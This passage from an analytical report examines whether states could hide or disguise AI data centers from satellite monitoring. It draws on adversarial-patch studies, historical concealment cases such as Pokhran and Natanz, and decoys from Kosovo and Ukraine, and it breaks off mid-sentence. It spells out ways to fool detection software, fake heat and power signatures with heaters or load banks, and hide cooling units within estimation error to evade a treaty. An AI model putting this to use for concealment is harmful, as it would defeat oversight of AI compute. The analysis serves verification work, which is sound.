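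Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used a nearly identical setup to examine how much of the effect survives in the physical world. Digitally adding the designed patterns to the roof in images lowered a standard measure of the detector's accuracy from 56 to 6 percent. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20 percent, so more than two-thirds of the drop came from covering the roof with something unusual and the rest from the special design.

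The printed patterns were less reliable. On a side street, roof patterns reduced the average score to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal value. In a car park, they reduced it to 21 percent in one test in the shade, but only to 75 percent in one in the sun. Patterns around the car had the largest effect on scores in the digital test, but the printed versions reduced scores only to 43 and 75 percent of normal. Designing the patterns with simulated rain, fog and snow didn't help.

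The most detailed study of viewing conditions is *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* by Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026). They simulated vehicles with a printed decal on top and counted how often a program that had found a vehicle without the decal missed it with the decal on. The table gives results for one of the programs they designed the decal to fool. The figures for height include only views from nearly overhead.

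| Viewing condition | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Within 10 degrees of directly overhead | 29 percent |
| 40 to 50 degrees from overhead | 4 percent |
| 60 to 70 degrees from overhead | 0 percent |
| Height of 19 to 30 meters | 69 percent |
| Height of 50 to 63 meters | 4 percent |
| Morning light | 17 percent |
| Midday light | 12 percent |
| Evening light | 11 percent |

Angle and distance mattered much more than light. The choice of program mattered too. Among four detectors that draw boxes around objects, the decal caused at most 2.6 percentage points more losses than an ordinary decal of the same size. Some programs that label every pixel were easier to fool. For one of them, the extra losses reached 60 percentage points, but it had correctly outlined only 27 percent of the vehicles in the first place.

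Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. The detector still detected the vehicle in all 21 comparisons, at simulated heights like those above. This result is statistically consistent with the decal working up to 13 percent of the time, so it doesn't rule out the 12 percent success rate predicted by the simulation. The researchers note that an earlier study of printed patterns, by Hartnett and colleagues, also found them much harder to use in practice than previous work had suggested.

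### From cars to buildings

None of these three experiments used a building or a satellite. Satellite images are coarser, which makes it harder to hide a car with a decal. A decal 2 meters wide would span about 36 pixels at the resolution Shrestha and colleagues designed for, but fewer than seven in a 30-centimeter satellite image. If one of the 45,000-square-meter halls at Abilene were square, its roof would span about 700 pixels on each side, so coarse resolution alone would not stop a roof-sized pattern from working.

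A builder also has only one building to hide, whereas most of the vehicle patterns had to work on many vehicles. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a printable pattern for one particular image, the program missed 26 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the pattern, compared with 3 percent for the general-purpose version on the same set of images. But a builder can't choose which image the other side will take. A fixed building appears in different sunlight and seasons and from different angles, and its owner may not know which program will analyze the images.

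Using several programs would make this kind of deception harder, because a pattern designed against one often has little effect on another. The analyst could review any building that at least one program flagged, although that would mean more false alarms.

### Fooling the analyst as well

A pattern that fools software may draw a person's attention. The patterned cars still looked like cars, and a data center with a strange design painted on its roof would still look like a large building with cooling equipment. An analyst who noticed the design would probably want to know why it was there.

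The analyst also has evidence that is unaffected by paint on a roof. Older pictures may show the cooling equipment arriving or the substation under construction, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing images taken over months or years. Epoch AI can order new satellite pictures as well as buy existing ones, so it isn't limited to pictures from the angle or season that suits a pattern best. A pattern designed for photographs also probably wouldn't work on radar or thermal images.

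In a wide search, however, the analyst sees only the buildings the software flags, so a pattern that keeps a site from being flagged doesn't have to fool a person. Checking a random sample of unflagged buildings would be a weak safeguard. If the software had missed all ten hidden sites, a sample of 1,000 buildings from the million would have only about a 1 percent chance of including one.

More pictures do not always correct a human analyst's mistake. Epoch AI's analysts misidentified cooling units at Fairwater that were in plain view, and they might have made the same error with more pictures from the same angle.

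A builder who expects both software and analysts to examine the imagery would therefore do better with an ordinary-looking warehouse than with a printed pattern, because the warehouse is unlikely to prompt a closer check by either.

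## Soviet maskirovka and the record of disguised strategic sites

No published experiment has tested whether a state can hide a data center from a rival for years, but states have disguised aircraft factories, uranium enrichment plants and preparations for nuclear tests. In most of the known cases, outsiders eventually learned what had been hidden and roughly how long it had stayed secret.

### Maskirovka as a doctrine

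The Soviet idea of maskirovka is broader than camouflage and includes anything that misleads an enemy about where a force is and what it plans to do. Its four main parts are concealment, imitation, demonstrative action and disinformation. Concealment and imitation correspond to the covers and decoys that a data center builder might use. Demonstrative action is real activity that the enemy is supposed to notice, such as moving troops toward a place where no attack is coming. Disinformation is false information planted in documents, radio messages or the press.

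Soviet planners tried to coordinate these measures. For example, they could hide a missile launcher under a net, place a dummy launcher 30 km away, send trucks to the dummy and mention it in radio messages. Together, these steps would give the enemy a consistent false picture and less reason to look for the real launcher.

The false picture also has to fit what the enemy expects. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare lists plausibility, timeliness and variety among the conditions for success. An observer will probably accept a warehouse in an industrial park but may question a barn with a large substation. Timing matters because a disguise only has to work while somebody is looking, and variety matters because an enemy learns to recognize a repeated trick.

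### Satellite warnings for Soviet air defense

*Problems of Camouflaging the Air Defense Forces of the Country* (Sozinov, 1974) applied these ideas to American satellites. Sozinov, a Soviet general, wrote the article in 1966 for a secret military journal, drawing on the experience of the Moscow Air Defense District. The CIA obtained it and circulated a translation in 1974.

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so Soviet trackers could calculate when one would pass over a site. Sozinov wanted command posts to receive this forecast up to three days ahead, large units two days ahead and smaller units at least one day ahead. During a pass, troops were to cover their equipment, limit movement and switch off any radar they did not need, while troops at dummy positions were to simulate activity and turn on obsolete radars.

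Permanent features were harder to hide. Sozinov considered roads the main clue to any large air defense site and reported that attempts to conceal long stretches had generally failed. Camouflage specialists were therefore supposed to help choose the location and join new roads to the existing network with as few forks and dead ends as possible. Sozinov also wanted a rule that no new site could enter service until its camouflage was complete.

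The article is good evidence of how the Soviet military planned to hide from satellites, but not of how well the plan worked. Sozinov mentions encouraging results from Soviet aerial photographs of camouflaged sites but gives no figures, and complains that troops lacked modern equipment.

Some Soviet deception worked. In a 1983 directive quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, President Ronald Reagan wrote that maskirovka had enjoyed "previously unsuspected success". American analysts had discovered many of these successes only by closely re-examining intelligence collected over many years.

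### Aircraft factories under fake suburbs

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American officials feared for aircraft factories on the West Coast. Army engineers and Hollywood set designers covered several of them with imitation suburbs of netting, canvas and painted streets. According to Yenne (2018), the suburb on top of Boeing's Plant 2 in Seattle covered 26 acres (about 105,000 square meters) and had 53 houses and about 300 artificial trees. Its area was more than twice the floor area of one hall at Abilene, so a builder could physically cover a data center the same way.

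The designers adapted the disguise to bomber crews, who would look straight down and have two minutes at most to study the target, so most of the fake houses were no more than six feet (1.8 meters) tall. At Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California, workers moved rubber cars around the streets and took laundry on and off the clotheslines so that repeated reconnaissance photographs would show signs of life. Factory chimneys and vents came up through the netting, and painters disguised them as fire hydrants.

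Yenne concludes that Japanese reconnaissance pilots almost certainly never saw these fake suburbs, so the disguise was probably never tested against the enemy. In the best-known American test, recounted in Lockheed Martin's *Lockheed During World War II* (2020), Colonel John Ohmer, who led the project, flew a general over Burbank at 5,000 feet and asked him to point out the plant, but the general could see only suburbs. The anecdote is weak evidence because it involves one observer on one flight, hosted by the disguise's designer.

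The disguised Douglas plant in Santa Monica confused even American pilots who knew the airfield was there. Some who were supposed to land there got lost and had to divert to other airports, so for a time the company stationed men with red flags at the ends of the runways. But the pilots had to find the airfield quickly from a moving plane, while a satellite analyst can spend weeks on one picture.

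An analyst today could expose the fake houses by their shadows. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a fake house 1.8 meters tall casts a shadow 1.8 meters long, or 6 pixels in an image with 30-centimeter pixels. A real house 5 meters tall would cast a shadow of about 17 pixels. The analyst could also look up an older picture of the factory, or recognize the site by the bend in the river. To hide the bend, the designer of the Seattle disguise proposed covering the Duwamish River and painting a false one with a different course, but the army never did it.

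### An enrichment plant in plain view

Iraq hid its main uranium enrichment plant mostly by choosing a method that nobody expected. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from less than 1 percent in natural uranium to the roughly 90 percent needed for a typical nuclear weapon. Most countries enrich uranium with centrifuges, but Iraq also used electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter ones turn more sharply. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it because it was inefficient and used a lot of electricity.

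In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, who served as inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, describe a program that employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The largest plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, had a main building of about 80 by 120 meters and a 175 MW substation. An underground line brought in power from a larger substation several kilometers away. The site had no air defenses or rows of fences to mark it as important, although the whole surrounding area was closed to outsiders.

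Before the war, intelligence agencies and outside experts had overlooked the possibility of Iraq using this method. During the war, American analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which convinced the Americans that the site mattered. They later bombed it heavily, along with a site 500 km away at Ash Sharqat that had identical buildings.

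Overhead pictures had shown that Tarmiya was important and had a twin, but not what the site was for. The first UN inspectors ruled out centrifuges and missiles from what they saw on the ground. The amount of power and the building's layout pointed to electromagnetic separation. Around the same time, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and described the project. Observers then saw trucks carrying large round objects that looked like magnet parts. In June 1991, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound, chased a convoy of about 100 trucks leaving through the back, and photographed the parts. Iraq then admitted to the program.

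The secret had lasted about nine years from the first experiments in 1982. Iraq helped protect it by ordering the magnets' iron cores from Europe in a rough form that would not raise suspicion, then finishing them at home. exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* also credits this purchasing strategy with keeping the program secret. The size of the workforce suggests that a state can employ thousands of people on a secret project for years before one of them tells outsiders enough to expose it.

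### India's preparations at Pokhran

India's 1998 nuclear tests are the clearest case of a state hiding activity from satellites at a site that American analysts were already watching. In late 1995, the analysts noticed preparations for a test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador showed an Indian official a satellite photograph, and India did not go ahead. The pictures were hard to interpret, though. Declassified emails collected by Burr (2013) describe the view as "clear as mud", and analysts could not tell whether workers had rearranged some cables or the satellite had just photographed them from a new angle.

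India also learned from the warning what American analysts looked for. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes how India avoided those signs three years later. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking spots by dawn. They put netting over the shafts and covered cables with sand and local plants. Scientists traveled in small groups under false names and wore army uniforms at the site to look like maintenance troops. Even senior ministers did not know of the decision, and Indian diplomats told their American counterparts that there would be no surprise tests.

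The new Indian government took office in late March 1998 and conducted the first tests on May 11, so the concealment had to last only about seven weeks. The United States learned of the tests from seismic stations and India's announcement.

Clark also says India drew satellites away from Pokhran by making preparations for a small missile test on the east coast look like those for a much larger missile. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official American review, said at a press conference that he "wouldn't give too much credence" to the story (Federation of American Scientists transcript, 1998). Jeremiah had access to classified records, while Clark relies on newspaper reports, so the diversion is best treated as unproven.

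Jeremiah thought American failure and Indian secrecy were about equally responsible for the surprise. After the tests, ten analysts spent about five days reviewing the evidence and found signs that something might have been going on. Before the tests, only one analyst had been regularly assigned to the task, and the agencies had collected far more pictures than they could examine. Similar activity had also occurred at Pokhran for years without a test, which made the signs in 1998 easier to dismiss.

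American expectations helped India as much as the netting did. Analysts and policymakers assumed that the new government would not risk sanctions by keeping its election promise on nuclear weapons. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, Best (1998) considers this tendency to dismiss decisions that seem irrational harder to fix than the organizational problems. According to Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, official reviews gave very similar reasons for the failure to predict India's first test in 1974.

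### Tunnels and buried halls

The uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, is underground, but its builders dug it from the surface and left the halls open to view for many months. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) puts the start of construction at about 2000. The Iranian opposition group that revealed the site in August 2002 said the cover story was a project to stop the spread of the desert, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003).

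Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, used the group's rough directions to find the plant in a commercial image from September 2002. They measured two halls, each about 190 by 170 meters, with very thick walls. Allowing roughly one square meter per centrifuge, they estimated the halls could hold about 50,000. By 2006, Iran had covered the halls with earth and concrete, so an analyst who first saw the site then would have had much less to measure.

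The opposition group probably did not discover the plant. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis argues that American intelligence was already watching the excavation and that somebody leaked the location to the group. The Americans had help from purchasing records and, Lewis believes, from an informant in the smuggling network that supplied Iran. The group also misidentified Natanz as a fuel production plant.

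Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, was harder to recognize because Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom, on a Revolutionary Guards base. Iran disclosed the plant in September 2009, when Western governments were about to do so. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) then reviewed older images and found covered tunnel entrances from 2004 onward, with construction materials beside them in June 2007. It concluded that work on the enrichment plant had begun during the year before the June 2007 image.

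Images of the Qom enrichment site in Iran had shown when people were working at the tunnel entrances but not what they planned to put inside. In *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, Brannan thought the tunnels had started as one of Iran's many ordinary military tunnel sites and that Iran chose them for enrichment sometime after March 2005. This may have been wrong. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2019) later examined documents from a secret Iranian archive and found that the site was part of the country's earlier nuclear weapons program, designed to produce enough uranium for at least one or two weapons per year.

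At Kumchang-ri in North Korea, American analysts made the opposite mistake. Satellite images from the late 1990s showed a large excavation in a mountainside, and officials suspected a hidden reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea agreed to a visit after months of negotiation. In May 1999, an American team found unfinished, empty tunnels that were poorly suited to either purpose. A second visit a year later found no change. From outside, the tunnels had looked much like those for an enrichment plant, and it took an inspection to tell the difference.

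### Arguments about a plain building

North Korea hid an enrichment plant in a large industrial building above ground at Kangson, near Pyongyang. It built the main hall in the early 2000s, but the site became public only in 2018, when Lewis and colleagues published its location. American intelligence had reportedly known about it for more than a decade.

For several years, outside analysts disagreed about the purpose of the main building at Kangson, North Korea. Its size and the wall around the site were consistent with a centrifuge hall. But Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), argued in 2020 that it lacked the air-conditioning equipment a centrifuge hall would need and was more likely a workshop for making parts. In September 2024, North Korea published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, among rows of centrifuges. The IAEA later judged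 that the room shown was consistent with the main building and a new annex.

Like Heinonen, Epoch AI inferred a building's use from the absence of visible cooling when it excluded Horinger's north zone from its estimate of AI capacity. The inference apparently failed at Kangson, either because the cooling equipment was out of sight or because the plant needed less of it than expected. It is stronger for a data center, which has far more heat to remove.

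### Covers over China's silos

In 2021, large dome-shaped shelters helped analysts find missile silos that China was building in its western deserts. The shelters covered many of the holes, and analysts had already seen similar ones at a missile training area. In June, Lewis and Decker Eveleth announced that they had found about 120 silo sites near the city of Yumen, a few kilometers apart in a regular grid. In July, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists searched for the same pattern and found a second field of about 110 near Hami. Another analyst soon found a third field.

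The shelters hid the inside of each silo during construction, though concealment may not have been their main purpose, since they also kept out dust and bad weather. But nothing else in the desert looked like them, and their standard design meant that analysts could use one known site as a template for finding the rest. Amazon's data centers in Mississippi became recognizable in the same way.

China kept the first silo field out of public view for a little over a year and the second for about four months. The number of silos is no longer secret, but the pictures don't show how many contain missiles.

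### What exposed each site

| Site and what it hid | Time hidden | What exposed it | What imagery showed by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed and Boeing, United States: aircraft factories | About three years | Nothing until their owners revealed them | Untested, since Japan probably never photographed them |
| Tarmiya, Iraq: electromagnetic enrichment | About nine years for the whole program | Iraq's reaction to bombing, a defector and inspections | An important site with an identical twin, but not its purpose |
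| Pokhran, India: test preparations | About seven weeks | The explosions | Signs that analysts pieced together only afterward |
| Natanz, Iran: centrifuge halls | About two years | Intelligence from several sources, then a leak | The size of the halls and the progress of construction |
| Fordow, Iran: centrifuges in a mountain | At least two years | Western intelligence | Tunnel entrances and periods of work |
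| Kangson, North Korea: centrifuge hall | About 15 years from the public | Intelligence, then outside researchers | A guarded industrial building of disputed purpose |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea: no nuclear plant | Not applicable | Inspection cleared it | A large excavation that analysts misread |
| Silo fields, China: missile silos | From four months to over a year | Commercial imagery | The location and number of silos |

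Only the Chinese silos became public mainly through imagery, and they had a distinctive shape, stood in open desert and numbered in the hundreds. Elsewhere, imagery was most useful for measuring a site, dating its construction or finding a second copy of a known design, and least useful for establishing what a plain building or a tunnel was for. An undeclared data center would be a single building or a small group, so in this respect it would resemble Kangson more than the silos.

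### From enrichment plants to data centers

Enrichment plants are a misleading guide to how easily a state could hide computing, because they need so little electricity. Enrichment work is measured in separative work units (SWU). Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 10,000 SWU per year could supply enough uranium for three nuclear weapons. Centrifuges use very roughly 50 to 300 kilowatt-hours per SWU, depending on the design. At the upper end:

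10,000 × 300 kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 340 kilowatts

That is the power of three or four racks of AI chips, and a 100 MW data center uses about 300 times as much. A state could run a militarily important enrichment plant in an ordinary workshop with an ordinary grid connection. Davis and Kay likewise considered a plant with 1,000 or more centrifuges relatively easy to conceal.

The difference in floor area is smaller. Albright and Hinderstein assumed that each centrifuge produces up to 5 SWU per year, so producing 10,000 SWU per year would take at least 2,000 machines and about 2,000 square meters. A 10 MW data center fits into about the same space. It would add little to a national AI program, whereas the enrichment plant could make its owner a nuclear power. A state would have to hide many such data centers, or a much larger one, to gain a comparable advantage.

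Of these sites, Tarmiya had the power supply closest to a data center's. Its 175 MW substation could have supplied more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, but analysts did not work out the site's purpose from it because they were not looking for a plant that used so much electricity. An analyst searching for hidden data centers today would treat a large power supply at a windowless building as a warning sign, except perhaps at an industrial plant.

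Satellites also pass far more often now. According to Geospatial World, satellites photographed Pokhran only once every 6 to 24 hours in the weeks before the 1998 tests, and Indian scientists knew the schedule. Planet Labs now photographs nearly all of the world's land about once a day, and many other commercial and government satellites can take sharper pictures or work at night. A builder would have to keep a disguise in place all the time instead of preparing for a few known passes.

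A data center could still reduce its activity during a pass, but idling the chips for 15 minutes during each of 20 daily thermal passes would lose it five hours of computing a day. The chillers would also stay in view, because an operator can't put away a cooling plant the way India put its trucks back by dawn. Some of their surfaces would probably still be warm.

A data center also has to stay hidden throughout construction and for as long as it runs, whereas India had to keep its weapons test secret only until the explosion. Outsiders found Natanz and the silo fields during construction, before most of the equipment was in place, which suggests that a builder starting on open ground would struggle to keep a data center hidden. Fordow is a more encouraging case for the builder because existing tunnels hid most of the later work, but Western intelligence still exposed the site before it produced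 anything.

In other ways, computing is easier to hide. Almost every country has ordinary data centers and warehouses, so an operator can pass off the building, the workers and the grid connection as part of one, while very few countries have an innocent use for thousands of centrifuges. Inspectors can also detect uranium particles on surfaces long after the centrifuges have been removed. Computers leave no comparable trace, so an operator who removed the chips before a visit might have only an unusually large power and cooling system to explain.

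### Deceptions that nobody found

Like Epoch AI's database, the historical record contains only sites that somebody found, so it leaves out the best deceptions. In principle:

Total hidden sites = sites found ÷ share of hidden sites that outsiders find

Suppose outsiders have found five hidden sites. If they find half of all such sites, there were 10 in total, but if they find only a tenth, there were 50. Nobody knows what share they find, and it can't be worked out from the five known cases.

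The recorded times are also biased. They leave out sites that are still secret, so the average probably understates how long concealment can last. But public dates can also overstate it, because governments often know about a site long before they say so. American intelligence knew about Natanz, and reportedly Kangson, well before the public did.

Military historians tend to find that deception usually works. Conley (2017), in *A History of Camouflage, Concealment, and Deception*, concludes that most deception operations have succeeded. That record is biased toward successes, since winning commanders like to describe their tricks after a war and writers have less reason to mention failed decoys. Most wartime deceptions also had to last only days or weeks, so their success rate is weak evidence about whether a building can stay hidden for years.

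Analysts' secrecy also makes the record worse. A report republished by The Black Vault (2016) found no public confirmation that intelligence agencies could reliably detect strategic deception, but warned that the public record is notoriously murky. An agency that sees through a disguise may keep quiet so that the other side doesn't improve it. India improved its disguise after the ambassador showed its officials the photograph of Pokhran.

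False alarms are probably missing from the record too. Kumchang-ri is famous because the suspicion leaked to the press and led to an inspection. When analysts suspect a tunnel and then drop the matter, nobody publishes the mistake. An inspector therefore can't use the known cases to estimate what share of suspicious sites hide something.

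## Decoys, false equipment and distorted estimates

A state can build decoys to cause false alarms, though North Korea may not have meant its empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri to cause one. Decoys can waste an observer's time or weapons, cast doubt on real discoveries, or make a force look larger than it is.

Most of the evidence comes from war. The European military cooperation body Finabel (2025) cites American studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage and deception greatly reduced attacks on the correct targets, especially when the plan included decoys. A decoy can also protect something beside it. In December 2026, Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons that Russian troops had left in plain view near much better hidden working equipment.

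### Tank counts in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, the Yugoslav army hid its tanks in barns, churches and forests and put out decoys. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001) describes fake tanks made of milk-carton material and wood-burning stoves with their chimneys tilted to look like guns. Some decoys held containers of water, which warmed in the sun and imitated a vehicle's heat in infrared images.

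Estimates of the damage differed enormously.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO reached its September figures by checking pilots' reports one at a time. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the results for 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 wrecks on the ground and had other evidence for 67 more hits. They classed 19 reports as duplicates and 9 as strikes on decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

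By that count, decoys drew only 5 percent of the strikes. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share would be 38 percent. Some of the 67 accepted hits may have been on decoys too, because NATO required only one source besides the pilot's report. That source could be cockpit video, in which a good decoy might look real.

*Nine Myths About Kosovo* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) argues that decoys mattered little because NATO hit only 25 of them, compared with 974 real targets of all kinds. But the figure of 25 includes only the decoys that investigators recognized. Lambeth reports that General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had already lowered the count of disabled tanks from 150 to 110 after learning that many had been decoys.

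The missing wrecks caused most of the dispute. Rebecca Grant, who had advised the US Air Force on its analysis of the war, writes in *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) that the Yugoslavs used about a hundred heavy transporters to take damaged tanks home. *Disjointed War* (2002), a study by the research organization RAND, doubts this. It says the army had few such transporters and that the survey team found no drag marks, although the general in charge of NATO's assessment said there were some. Newsweek's side replied in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the assessors had evidence for only 77 tank hits until they reclassified 16 duplicates as separate hits.

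An arms control agreement offered another check, since it required Yugoslavia to declare its weapons to neighboring states every year. Yugoslavia reported 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later, a drop of 9, but the survey team had found 14 wrecked tanks. The declarations must have left out some losses or included replacements, so they could not settle the question either.

One of the pilots, Haun, later visited six of the sites he had attacked and interviewed witnesses, as he describes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019). The witnesses confirmed his reports wherever he had seen the target himself, but not for the one strike where he had only inferred it. In that strike, he attacked a large metal barn because heavy vehicles had left tracks leading to it and there were empty earthworks like those used for tanks. Analysts who infer from a building's exterior that it contains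 computers face a similar risk. Haun's sample is small, though, and unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas with the most decoys.

### Wood, rubber and paint in Ukraine

In 2022, Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher. According to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, which relays a Washington Post report, the copies could look the same as real launchers through a Russian drone's camera. An unnamed Ukrainian official said the copies had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) gives prices of $1 million to $6.5 million per missile, so 10 would have cost Russia $10 million to $65 million.

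Army Recognition reported that Russia also claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than Ukraine had received, while the Pentagon said all 16 still worked. The Pentagon's statement is good evidence that the Russian claims were false, but it doesn't show how many of the errors came from decoys and how many from exaggeration.

Russia also uses decoys on a large scale. *120 миллионов на надувные самолеты и танки* (24 Канал, 2026) cites an estimate from trade records that Russia has imported at least $120 million of inflatable aircraft and tanks from China since February 2022. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the price at a few hundred dollars each. At $500 each, $120 million would buy 240,000 decoys, which seems too many, so the total probably includes much more expensive models or other goods.

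The cheapest decoys were aircraft that Russia painted on the ground at its air bases, and they were easy to expose. According to Mind's *At the Engels airfield, Russians draw bombers on the ground*, two painted bombers stood out in a September 2023 satellite image because they cast no shadows, and one was visibly unfinished. Kyiv Post reported that Ukrainian military intelligence told an interviewer that satellites had recorded the decoys being painted. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) shows a British defense ministry image of an attack helicopter parked on top of a painted fighter in Crimea.

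The War Zone points out that radar satellites would also expose the paintings. Flat paint lacks the metal corners that make a real aircraft bright in a radar image. Three-dimensional decoys containing some metal would be harder to rule out this way.

The wooden launchers probably worked better than the painted bombers partly because observers had less time to examine them. A drone operator who spots a launcher has to report it before it drives away, while an analyst can study an air base or a data center for weeks.

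### Building a whole false data center

Nobody has publicly identified a decoy data center, so we can judge how plausible one is only from what it would cost and the signs that analysts look for.

A convincing decoy data center would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a real one costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to the building, land and utilities. At 100 MW, a complete copy without the servers and networking would cost about $1.2 billion, nearly a third of the $3.8 billion cost of the real site. An inflatable fighter, by contrast, costs a tiny fraction of the price of a real one. A builder could save money by leaving out indoor pipes and wiring, but would still need the land, the hall, the outdoor equipment and a power line.

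The site would also have to look warm. This is cheaper than it sounds, because a thermal camera records almost none of the heat in the exhaust. Suppose the builder wants 5,000 square meters of dummy cooling equipment to be 10°C warmer than its surroundings. In a light breeze, each square meter loses roughly 20 watts for every degree:

5,000 × 10 × 20 = 1,000,000 watts = 1 MW

With electric heaters, a decoy site could imitate the thermal image of a 100 MW data center using about 1 MW of power, or a few megawatts if fans blew air across the equipment. The Yugoslav army used water containers warmed by the sun for the same purpose. Thermal imaging would still expose unheated dummy units, but not those of a builder who knew about the test and prepared for it.

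The substation is harder to fake because its transformers warm up only when power flows through them. A builder could draw that power with load banks, which turn electricity into heat. A presentation published by Datacenter Forum recommends load banks that mimic the power use and cooling needs of AI work for testing new sites before handover. A false site with 100 MW of load banks would pass almost any test of heat or power, because it really would be using 100 MW. Running them all year would cost $44 million if electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour. It would also use power that could have run real chips, which may be a bigger loss for a state short of electricity.

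Construction and traffic are harder to fake. The builder would have to spend many months building the site in view of satellites, then keep sending staff, cars and deliveries every week. A crew that unloaded empty casings in the open could give a false site away, as the painters did at Engels.

An empty or idle hall would be much cheaper to operate because it needs no heat and little traffic. It might deceive trackers who assume that a finished building is in use. Epoch AI counted the third building at one site as operational from June 30, 2026, because an image from May 15 had shown little construction left. This raised the site's estimated IT power from 158 to 237 MW and more than doubled its estimated computing capacity. The assumption is reasonable for a company, which loses money on an idle hall, but a state might keep one empty on purpose.

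A state could also use empty halls to discredit its observers. If inspectors demanded access to three suspicious buildings and found nothing, other governments might be slower to support a fourth demand.

### Idle and hidden cooling units

Adding or hiding cooling units at a working data center is cheaper than building a fake one. Suppose a site has 100 identical units, each supporting 1 MW of IT power. The table shows the IT power an analyst would estimate if the owner added 30 idle units or hid 30 of the original 100. The ranges use Epoch AI's usual error, a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

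| | Units in view | Estimated IT power | Likely range | Actual IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 100 | 100 MW | 71 to 140 MW | 100 MW |
| 30 idle units added | 130 | 130 MW | 93 to 182 MW | 100 MW |
| 30 units out of view | 70 | 70 MW | 50 to 98 MW | 100 MW |

Adding 30 units raises the estimate by 30 percent, which an analyst could easily mistake for ordinary error. Hiding 30 has a slightly larger effect, because it leaves the actual power 43 percent above the estimate, just outside the range. The owner could hide at most 28 units and stay within the range, or add as many as 40.

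The direction of the error matters because owners have different reasons to mislead. If a treaty capped each site at 80 MW, the owner in this example would want to hide units so that the site appeared to be 10 MW under the limit when it was actually 20 MW over. If a state did the same at ten sites, the estimates would miss 300 MW, enough for roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

An owner who wants prestige, investors or deterrence would rather have a data center look bigger than it is. xAI exaggerated the capacity of Colossus 2 in its announcements, and installing extra chillers that sat idle would have made the claim harder to refute. Exaggerating capacity could backfire for a state if a rival responded by building more.

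Overstatement could also help a state evade a treaty. If negotiators set each country's limit as a share of its existing capacity, a state could get a higher limit by adding false equipment to its sites beforehand. The same equipment could later help it account for missing chips. A state that had bought enough chips for 130 MW could declare them all at the 100 MW site and run 30 MW of them elsewhere. The 130 visible cooling units would support the declaration, so only someone who counted the chips would notice the shortfall.

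Extra cooling units don't prove that the owner meant to deceive anyone. Operators install spare units to cover repairs and hot days, and may install others early for chips that arrive later. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha site appear to have a surplus far larger than 30 percent, and nobody suggests that Google was trying to mislead imagery analysts.

A shortage of visible units is harder to explain as ordinary caution, but the owner might have enclosed some of them for an innocent reason, such as reducing noise.

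### Checking a suspicious count

An analyst can begin by comparing the cooling units with the substation and backup generators. Suppose each unit cools 1 MW of computing and the electrical equipment can power 100 MW. If 130 units are visible, 30 of them may be spare or false. If only 70 are visible, the shortfall suggests that some cooling is out of view. One mismatch is weak evidence of deception, since ordinary sites can also have spare transformers or too few generators.

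The comparison is much stronger across several sites. If the substation method is as accurate as the cooling method, and errors are independent between methods and between sites, the cooling estimate for one site would be at least 30 percent below its substation estimate by chance about one time in six. An average shortfall that large across ten sites would happen by chance only about once in 800 times. Sites with a shared design tend to share errors, so the real chance would be higher. Still, a state that hid the same share of cooling units at every site would be easier to catch than one that hid that share at a single site.

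Images from many dates can help separate idle units from working ones, because spinning fans leave colored fringes in some satellite pictures. Suppose each real unit runs half the time and an analyst has eight clear images from different days. The chance that a real unit is off in all eight is:
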